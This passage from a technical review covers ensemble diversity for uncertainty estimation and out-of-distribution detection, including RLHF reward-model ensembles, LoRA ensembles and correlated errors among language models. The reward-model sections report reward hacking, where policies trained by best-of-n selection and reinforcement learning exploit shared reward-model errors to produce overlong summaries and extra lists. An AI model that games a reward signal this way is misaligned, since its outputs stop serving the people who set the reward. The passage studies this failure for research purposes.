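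When members' disagreement determined which comparisons the ensemble learned from next, it learned no better than from comparisons chosen at random, even though its combined probabilities matched people's choices well. If disagreement indicates gaps in what the members have learned, the comparisons it selected should have been especially informative.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on part of the data, using that model's labels, so they could calculate the error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error.

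Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one language model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the weights stay close to the pre-trained ones, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving recommend pre-training several smaller language models instead. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that the result might be specific to judging summaries.

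They also suggest that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough, because the correlation rose with the number of members. This seems optimistic, since some of the rise probably reflects a more precise measurement of disagreement. If predictions are normally distributed, a variance estimated from three members has a typical error of √(2/2), or 100%. With 42 members the error is √(2/41), or about 22%, so adding more would remove little noise.

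### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of trained parameters by freezing each pre-trained weight matrix W₀ and adding the product BA of two small trainable matrices. Matrix A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and every member's encoder computes exactly what the pre-trained model computes.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that reward models built this way estimated uncertainty poorly, and they also attribute this to a lack of diversity. They propose stacking the members' A matrices into one and encouraging a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the matrix's overall size. This ratio is small if the A matrices are copies and large if their rows point in different directions. They report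 that the diversified ensembles estimate uncertainty well.

But the ratio is an imperfect measure of diversity. With N members and r rows in each A, it cannot exceed √(Nr). Long random rows are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the stacked matrix is already close to this maximum before training, when all the encoders compute the same function. The extra term can therefore keep the A matrices from becoming alike without making the members' outputs differ.

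Gillis and Spadon found this problem with two-layer heads on handwritten digits. When they penalised similar weights, their measure of diversity between the heads' outputs stayed at 0.015, the same as without a penalty, because the next layer cancelled the effect. Penalising correlated values instead raised the measure to 0.52.

### Five pre-training seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made the comparison that Gleave and Irving had recommended. They pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (base, with 220 million parameters; large, with 770 million; and XL, with 3 billion). The five models at each size differed only in their seed, which determined both the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models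 per size.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The XL models agreed with people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when Eisenstein and colleagues shifted the data using best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. As n grows, the system is more likely to keep an answer whose reward is mistakenly high.

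The table shows the average reward that three kinds of model assign to the summary selected as the best of 64: the model that selected it, other models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, and models pre-trained separately.

| T5 size | Selecting model | Same pre-training | Different pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Large | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| XL | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

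For the XL models, the selecting model's reward was 0.53 higher than the reward from separately pre-trained models. It was only 0.25 higher than the reward from models with the same pre-training, which is 47% of the first difference. At the two smaller sizes, the corresponding figures were 27% and 29%. Most of the overestimate was therefore shared by models with the same pre-training. The true overestimate could be larger, because separately pre-trained models may share errors too.

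Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and selected the answer with the highest average reward. The models in a fine-tuned ensemble shared one pre-training seed, while those in a pre-trained ensemble each had a different one. The table shows the win rate, which is the percentage of prompts for which a larger T5 reward model preferred the selected answer to one written without selection. Answers were selected from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue replies.

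| Task and T5 size | Single model | Shared pre-training | Different pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, base | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, large | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, XL | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, base | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, large | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, XL | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Ensembles of separately pre-trained models gave the best result in every row. On summaries, ensembles with shared pre-training achieved only about 40% as much gain, for example 2.0 points instead of 4.7 with XL models. On dialogue, they achieved 50% to 70% as much.

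The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the XL models with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles of separately pre-trained models were still clearly better on summaries, but on dialogue the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly. Single models were significantly worse on both tasks.

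Subtracting the members' standard deviation from the average reward, to avoid answers they disagreed on, made little difference. It raised the win rate on summaries from 72.1% to 73.1% for the separately pre-trained base models and lowered it from 90.0% to 89.5% for XL. Most of the gain came from averaging, as the complementary-error explanation predicts.

Reinforcement learning creates a stronger shift because it trains the language model itself to produce answers with high rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues limited this shift with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the weakest penalty on the summary task, the larger T5 model's final reward was 1.43 after training against a single large reward model, 1.56 with an ensemble that shared pre-training and 2.04 with one pre-trained separately. With XL reward models, the figures were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so separate pre-training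 had almost no advantage when the ensemble averaged its rewards. When the ensemble used the median, the final reward was 2.21 with shared pre-training and 2.43 with separate pre-training.

### Failures that all the reward models shared

Even separate pre-training did not prevent some failures. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After reinforcement learning, about half of answers did, both with an ensemble of five separately pre-trained models and with each of three of its members used alone.

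Summaries of online posts became about twice as long, and so did the passages they copied from the posts. In a third task, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All the ensemble members gave these changes higher rewards, so averaging the rewards did not prevent them. Ensembles of either kind helped only a little on the third task.

The long summaries resemble the input (10, 0, 0) in the linear example. People slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, and all the reward models apparently extended that preference to lengths far beyond those in the data. The members all have the length feature and use it in the same way. They learned to do so from the preference data, which does not change with the pre-training seed. The lists are harder to explain, because preferred answers in the data did not contain more lists.

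Eisenstein and colleagues measured how useful the rewards remained under a shift, which is robustness rather than OOD detection. They did not set a threshold on disagreement or count how many shifted answers it would flag, so FPR95 can't be inferred directly from a win rate of 90%. The shared failures are still relevant to detection, because if every member gives a long summary a similarly high reward, neither their average nor their disagreement will reveal a problem.

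### The quality of the shared features

*RewardUQ* compares heads on frozen features with LoRA ensembles, using Qwen 3 language models. The frozen features come either from a general Qwen 3 model or from a version trained as a reward model on about 26 million pairs of answers, each marked with the preferred answer. It ranks the methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors.

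With the general model, heads on frozen features did worse than LoRA ensembles, which can adjust every layer. The heads did considerably better with the specialised model, though no method was best in all cases. Their improvement fits the shared-encoder argument, because further training on preferences can add distinctions that the heads need. That training improves the features all the heads share but does not make the heads more independent. *RewardUQ* does not test OOD detection or ensembles of separately pre-trained models.

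### A robot model whose members share a trunk

When ensemble members share most of their weights, their disagreement may be too small overall but still larger on the inputs where it should be. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, studied a five-member ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The members share one recurrent network and have separate small heads, so each member has 89% of its parameters in common with the others.

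In Singh's versions of this ensemble, the average error after one step was 3.8 times the members' spread. For normally distributed errors the ratio should be 0.80, so the spread was nearly five times too small. Replacing the shared network with independently trained models improved the ratio after 100 steps by a factor of 1.8. But those ensembles also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and Singh had too little data to confirm a difference between ensembles of equal size.

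Disagreement nevertheless ranked errors well, and a detector depends on the ranking rather than the scale. In the publicly released model, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps. Errors grow over longer forecasts, but disagreement predicted them better than the number of steps did.

Singh's result is a counterexample to the idea that a shared encoder makes disagreement useless, and it contrasts sharply with Gleave and Irving's 0.36. However, Singh used recordings of one robot with one gait, and the released model may have been trained on the same recordings. The test also concerns the size of errors on ordinary movements, not the detection of unfamiliar ones.

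### Training heads to disagree

The counter-case is stronger where engineers train heads to disagree away from the familiar data. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, did this with spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. They trained the networks to classify satellite images and then froze them. Their method for training five heads on each has three steps:

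1. Blur a random 30% of the training images.
2. On the clean images, train every head to give the correct label.
3. On the blurred images, train the heads to make different predictions, by increasing the average KL divergence of each head's prediction from the mean of all five.

The method needs no OOD images. Anumasa and colleagues chose blur because separately trained networks disagreed strongly on blurred images. The table gives FPR95 in percent for two OOD sets, UCM and AID, with the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction as the detection score.

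| Encoders and heads | Transformer, UCM | Transformer, AID | Convolutional, UCM | Convolutional, AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder, one head | 43.7 | 42.6 | 44.3 | 42.5 |
| One encoder, five heads trained to disagree | 23.4 | 22.5 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Five encoders, one head each | 23.7 | 22.9 | 33.6 | 31.8 |
| Three encoders, five ordinary heads each | 22.3 | 20.0 | 34.3 | 31.9 |
| Three encoders, five heads each trained to disagree | 14.8 | 13.1 | 32.0 | 31.1 |

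With the transformer, five heads on one encoder did as well as five complete networks. But Mahalanobis distance on a single transformer's features also reached 23.0% on UCM and 22.1% on AID. The features evidently already contained the information needed to detect the shift, and the new heads made the predictions reflect it. With the convolutional network, the same training gave only about half the gain of five complete networks on UCM and a third on AID.

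Adding two more encoders improved both networks further. This suggests that the encoders' features differed in useful ways, although the number of heads also rose from five to 15. A test with 15 heads on one encoder would show how much of the improvement came from the extra heads alone.

The method was less successful on images of land types that overlap with the training classes. With mutual information as the score, FPR95 for one encoder was 47.4% with the transformer and 49.9% with the convolutional network, compared with 35.2% and 31.2% for five complete networks. These images probably have features close to those of the training classes, which should make them the hardest for heads on a shared encoder to detect.

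### Perturb-and-Correct

A further remedy changes the encoder itself after training. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds an ensemble from one finished network:

1. Copy the network and add random changes to the weights of one hidden layer.
2. Run training images through both the original and the altered copy.
3. Refit the next layer of the copy by least squares, so that its outputs on those images match the original's as closely as possible.
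4. Repeat with new random changes for each member, then average the members' predictions and use the entropy as the detection score.

The members then agree on familiar images because the refitted layer cancels the effect of the changes. This correction may fail on unfamiliar images, causing the members to disagree.

In the linear example, this method can recover the discarded direction. Suppose the random change adds a small weight δₘ from x₃ to the first feature, which becomes x₁ + δₘx₃. The training inputs all have x₃ = 0, so their features do not change and the next layer needs no correction. But for the input (1, 0, 2), the output is now 1 + 2δₘ. If δₘ is 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 for three members, their outputs are 1.2, 0.6 and 1.6. The members therefore disagree on an input that heads on the frozen encoder could not distinguish from a familiar one.

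Trained on CIFAR-10, the method had an FPR95 of 33.1% on near-OOD images, compared with 40.4% for five separately trained networks. Quint uses the OpenOOD benchmark, which defines FPR95 the other way round, so these figures may be the percentages of familiar images wrongly flagged as OOD. The method's lead in AUROC was smaller, at 91.6% to 91.1%. The ensembles probably also differed in size, since Quint's compute comparison assumes 50 altered copies. Even so, the method matched a standard seed ensemble with one training run and at most about 100 seconds of further computation.

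The result does not extend to every network. For a large transformer trained on ImageNet, Quint altered only the last block, so the members shared almost the whole encoder. On near-OOD images, Quint reached an AUROC of 76.5%, better than maximum softmax probability (73.5%) but worse than Mahalanobis distance (78.8%). On far-OOD images, Quint reached 87.9% and Mahalanobis distance 92.6%.

Quint also tested models that predict the motion of simulated robots, with random actions as the shift. AUROC was 0.998 for a four-legged robot but only 0.343 for a humanoid, well below chance. Quint notes that the members will still agree on an unfamiliar input if the random changes affect it the same way they affect the training inputs, because the correction then works there too.

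### What a frozen encoder cannot recover

Perturb-and-Correct can recover a detail that the altered layer ignores, but not one that an earlier, unaltered layer has already removed. In a frozen encoder no layer changes, so adding heads, penalizing similar heads and training them on blurred images do not change φ(x). An unfamiliar input with the same features as a familiar one therefore still gets the same detection score as that input. If many OOD inputs have such features, no combination of heads can reduce FPR95 below the minimum they set.

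Li and colleagues' network for airplanes, cats and trucks comes close to this case, because its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. Heads trained to disagree might use the small differences that remain, but they could not recover the differences the encoder lost. To recover those, an engineer would have to retrain the encoder, use an earlier layer that still separates the two animals, or add another encoder. A separately pre-trained encoder might keep the missing distinction, but it could also learn to discard it.

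## Shared features and errors in separately trained models

Separately pre-trained models inherit no weights from each other, but they may still learn the same features because their training data overlap, their objectives reward similar things, or the task has few good solutions. Some researchers argue that large models are becoming more alike for these reasons, which would make independent ensemble members harder to find.

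### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are both partial views of the same reality, and larger models recover more of it.

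To compare an image model with a language model, they used about a thousand Wikipedia images with captions:

1. For each image, find the ten images whose features are closest to it in the image model.
2. For its caption, find the ten captions whose features are closest to it in the language model.
3. Compute the share of those neighbours that the two lists have in common.
4. Average this share over all the pairs.

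Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with image models. Among 78 image models, those that solved more test tasks also resembled each other more. The overlap between image and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so the models clearly have something in common, but most of their neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

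"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained models converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. A model that must solve many tasks has to keep more distinctions, so its features should respond to more kinds of shift. But a preference for simple solutions could make every model drop the same details, and shifts in those details would then be harder to detect.

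Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which every kind of observation records events without losing information. Certain contrastive models then learn features whose dot product is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur close together. The right side depends only on the events, so models of images and of text learn the same similarities. Two observations get identical features only if they occur equally often with every observation. Convergence in this world would therefore erase few distinctions.

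Real observations lose information. For example, a caption rarely records the lighting in a photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information, and they found more overlap between models when captions were more detailed. They also say that models built for one narrow purpose might not converge.

### Objections to the evidence

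*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the features are unrelated. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance similarities can appear. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair.

Gröger and colleagues correct similarity scores by shuffling one model's inputs so that images and captions no longer match, then recomputing the similarity many times. They count only the amount by which the original score exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. The correction lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures overall similarity, and language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together,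 but not on the distances between them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that models agree even on which images are neighbours. With only a thousand images to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the neighbours chosen by DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The models share broad categories but organise the details differently. In the paper's illustration, the image model matches a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a car of the same make in any pose.

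Koepke and colleagues also cite 2025 work in which the similarity between encoders depended on how much information their inputs shared. In other work, networks behaved alike even though their internal features did not match.

Shared architecture may explain some of the similarity too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Random networks have learned nothing, so a high CKA is not good evidence that two models represent the world in the same way.

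In the latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they test different things. They rank the tests by strength, from agreement on a few neighbours up to agreement on every distance. They point out that ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of a thousand, so the fall in overlap at least partly reflects a finer comparison. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction could remove the trend in CKA because it corrected a maximum over layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, so convergence on overall structure remains an open question.

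*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) instead separates the relations between inputs from their exact distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds convergence in the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. They calculate that about 88% of the tree links two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure adds little information beyond neighbour overlap.

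### Which similarities matter for detection

Two models can have perfect neighbour overlap even if only one of them detects a shift, because overlap compares which neighbours an input has, while a nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to them. Suppose every test image has the same nearest training image in both models. In the first model, the distance to that image is 1 for an ID image and 3 for an OOD image, while in the second it is 1 for both. Only the first model detects the shift.

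The second model would be redundant if the two agreed more strongly and put all the distances in the same order. Nearest-neighbour distance would then rank every input identically in both models, so the two detectors would have the same FPR95 and miss the same images.

Shi and colleagues prove that separately trained encoders can become redundant in a simplified model of contrastive training. With enough data, two different objectives produced distances in the same order but of different sizes. However, several of their predictions failed on ordinary trained networks, so the proof does not show that real encoders become redundant.

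The objection by Koepke and colleagues is also less reassuring than it looks for an ensemble of image models. The overlap collapsed between image and text models but stayed stable between models of the same kind of input, such as two image encoders.

Similarity measures therefore do not settle the question. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues took a more direct approach with image classifiers by checking whether separately trained models make the same mistakes. The largest studies of this kind use language models.

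### When two language models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
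|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

They then estimated how the models' characteristics affect this rate. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

Accuracy mattered more on Helm. For two models from different developers, the predicted rate was 60% if both had average accuracy and 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. The effect of accuracy remained after Kim and colleagues accounted for the developer, so buying models from different companies does not ensure independent errors. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors of language-model judges from different companies were about as correlated as errors of judges from the same company.

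The effect of accuracy could have other causes. When two accurate models are both wrong, the question is usually hard and may have one especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because models that chose the truly correct option would count as sharing an error.

Some models may also be less separate than they appear. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. Engineers can't confirm that a model was independently pre-trained unless they can see how it was trained.

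### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For one question, the observed agreement is Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each sampled independently from its own probabilities. CAPA averages this value over all questions.

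The expected agreement describes two independent models that are equally good. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. With n options per question,

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. Here are two pairs of models that always answer with full confidence, on questions with four options:

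| Accuracy of both models | Expected agreement | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.3% | 86.9% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 0.30 |

The accurate pair agrees far more often, but both pairs exceed their expected agreement by the same fraction of the maximum possible excess. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas an earlier measure, error consistency, counts them as agreement because both models are wrong.

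Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises as language models become more capable. This corrected measure supports Kim and colleagues' result that better models make more similar mistakes. Part of the rise could come from models becoming more confident. Two identical models have a CAPA of zero if they spread their probability evenly over four options, and their CAPA would approach 1 as they became fully confident. But Goel and colleagues saw consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

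### Fifteen models and Colombian law

Shared errors can make an ensemble's majority vote less accurate than its best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 language models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of the questions, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

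Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' average accuracy of about 75% supports this explanation, because if 15 such models erred independently, a majority would be right on at least 98% of questions.

The models' unequal quality also contributed. The vote beat all but the four strongest of the 15 models. A vote gives the weakest model, at 57.7%, as much influence as the best one, and a weak detector causes the same problem in an average.

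The 98.4% figure is about what random guessing would produce. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time. At least four models were right on about 91% of the questions, which is more informative. So on most questions, several models had the right answer and could have corrected the others, but voting could not identify which models were right.

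There were only five questions that every model failed, and some of these were faulty. One referred to a document that the models did not receive, and Manrique and colleagues describe another as ambiguous. A common failure can come from the test instead of from shared features, as it can when photographs in OOD test sets contain known objects.

They also grouped the models by how often two models chose the same option. The strongest models formed a group regardless of developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But unlike CAPA, this measure doesn't correct for accuracy, and models that are right about 87% to 90% of the time must agree on most questions whether or not they make similar mistakes.

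### From wrong answers to missed shifts

These studies count wrong answers to questions, while a detector fails when it accepts an unfamiliar input. The two can come apart. Suppose that two members give a wrong answer and that each flags an input when its highest probability is below 0.6:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Same wrong answer? | Members' own scores | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, 0.95 | B, 0.95 | Yes | Both accept | Low |
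| B, 0.40 | B, 0.40 | Yes | Both flag | Low if the other probabilities match |
| B, 0.95 | C, 0.95 | No | Both accept | High |

Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between the first two rows, although the detector fails only in the first. In the third row, the members give different answers but all miss the input unless the detector measures disagreement. So a 60% rate of matching wrong answers can't be converted into a rate of shared misses.

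Agreement between models can also be correct. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models' agreement was correct. Similarly, ensemble members that all flag an unfamiliar image are highly correlated but make no error.

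### When shared features cause common misses

Whether a shared feature causes the models to miss the same shift depends on whether the feature's value on the shifted input differs from its values in training.

Let each input be four numbers, x₁ to x₄. In training, x₁ varies between −1 and 1 and the others are always zero. Each member keeps x₁, which it needs for its task, and one other number. Its detection score is the distance from its features to the nearest training features. Now change one number from 0 to 2:

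| Extra feature of members 1 and 2 | Number that changes | Feature shared? | Shift registered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₂ | x₂ | Yes | Yes | Both flag the input |
| x₂ and x₂ | x₃ | Yes | No | Common miss |
| x₂ and x₃ | x₂ | No | Yes, by member 1 | Member 1 flags, member 2 accepts |
| x₂ and x₃ | x₄ | No | No | Common miss |

When the members share a feature that responds to the shift, one model is enough to detect it, so the ensemble adds little. This kind of convergence is still good for detection because little is missed. The idealised version of the Platonic hypothesis predicts such convergence.

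When ensemble members share a feature that the shift does not change, they can all accept the shifted input. For example, two versions of Li and colleagues' classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks might both accept dogs. A member with different features can help. If member 2 kept x₃ instead of x₂, it would detect the change in x₃.

An ensemble can help most when only one member detects the shift, as with Bhuyan's three encoders, provided that averaging does not weaken that member's signal.

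In the last row, the members have different features, but the ensemble still fails because neither feature responds to x₄. Dissimilar features make it more likely that some member responds to a shift, but an engineer can't tell from feature similarity alone whether any member does.

The table is based on the assumption that an unusual value of any feature counts as a warning in each score. This was not true of the reward models that favoured overlong summaries.

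The number of images that every model misses does not show which of these situations caused the misses. ZODE's six ImageNet models all missed the same 16.6% of the SUN images. This could happen because the models share features, because their different features all fail to respond, or because their scores ignore useful features. An engineer with examples of the missed images could train a simple classifier on each model's features to separate those images from ID images. If the classifier worked on held-out images, that model's features would contain the necessary distinction, and a better score might use it. If it failed for every model, another encoder would be a more promising remedy.

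### Disagreement between different language models

Several recent studies use disagreement between separately trained language models as a warning of errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let one model answer a question and give the answer to a second model, the verifier. They then compute how improbable the answer is according to the verifier:

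cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log qₜ)

where qₜ is the verifier's probability for the answer's t-th token (a word or part of a word) and T is the number of tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the result is 1/√0.01 = 10. A higher value suggests an error.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, while the entropy of the answering model had 0.59. AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. The results varied widely between pairs, as this selection shows:

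| Test | Answering model | Verifier | AUROC, own entropy | AUROC, cross-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo-7B | Qwen-7B | 0.503 | 0.896 |
| MMLU | Llama-1B | Llama-3-8B | 0.654 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | 0.658 | 0.704 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | 0.859 | 0.772 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | Llama-1B | Qwen-7B | 0.804 | 0.688 |

The verifier helped most where the answering model's own entropy was nearly useless. On TriviaQA, where that entropy already worked well, the verifier's perplexity often did worse. This resembles the ImageNet-O result, where disagreement was most useful on images that a single network classified confidently.

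The verifier was sometimes the more accurate model. Qwen-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo-7B 56%, so an engineer could use Qwen's answers instead. But Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation between the accuracy gap and the AUROC on MMLU, which suggests that a verifier need not be stronger to be useful.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) addresses questions that a model answers the same way every time. Repeated sampling gives no warning if the model is consistently wrong, but another model may give an answer with a different meaning. Across ten tasks with long answers, combining the variation within one model with disagreement between models of similar size identified errors better than using the variation alone.

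Both methods depend on the second model not repeating the first model's mistake. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports that mixing Llama, Mistral and Qwen models made their errors more varied, but warns that models with similar training data may agree on a falsehood.

### Where models agreed on a wrong answer

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) answered each question separately, and Liu checked how reliable their unanimous answers were.

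| Test | Unanimous answers that were right | Questions on which all four gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Agreement between models was a very reliable sign that a mathematical answer was correct. On MMLU-Pro, however, a detector that flagged disagreement would have accepted wrong answers to 143 of 1,000 questions. Common misconceptions are a better explanation for these shared errors than Liu's suggestion that ten-option questions force wrong answers to coincide, because more options should make accidental matches rarer.

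The GPQA figure is less certain. The published percentages imply that all four models agreed on only about 26 of 198 questions and were wrong on six of those. Liu inspected the shared errors and traced them to common conventions, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found similar overlap on GPQA in an exploratory comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and Anthropic's Claude models. In the two smaller size classes, models from the two companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. GPT-4.1 also often repeated its own mistakes. When at least 80% of its repeated answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

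Using models from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between errors in Liu's tests. The correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of one family and 0.47 across families. By the earlier formula, four answers with these error correlations are equivalent to about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent ones, respectively.

Liu's formula for unanimous errors shows how much such a correlation matters. It assumes that questions vary in difficulty, so that models tend to fail on the same ones. If each of M models is wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that all of them are wrong is

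e × (ek + 1)/(k + 1) × ... × (ek + M − 1)/(k + M − 1), where k = 1/ρ − 1

Multiplying the probability that all M models are wrong by sᴹ gives the probability that they all choose the same wrong answer, where s is the probability that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer. With e = 30% and ρ = 0.47, four models are all wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. If s is 0.6, they all give the same wrong answer on about 1.5% of questions.

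The same calculation can describe detection if e is the share of OOD inputs that each member misses. A detector based on disagreement might still catch inputs that the members confidently assign to different classes, so s would matter. For a detector that flags an input when any member's score is high, only the 11.4% matters. With ten members, this falls to 5.7%, and it keeps falling slowly as more are added, because the formula assumes that each new member has some chance of catching any given input. That assumption fails for a shift that no available model can detect.
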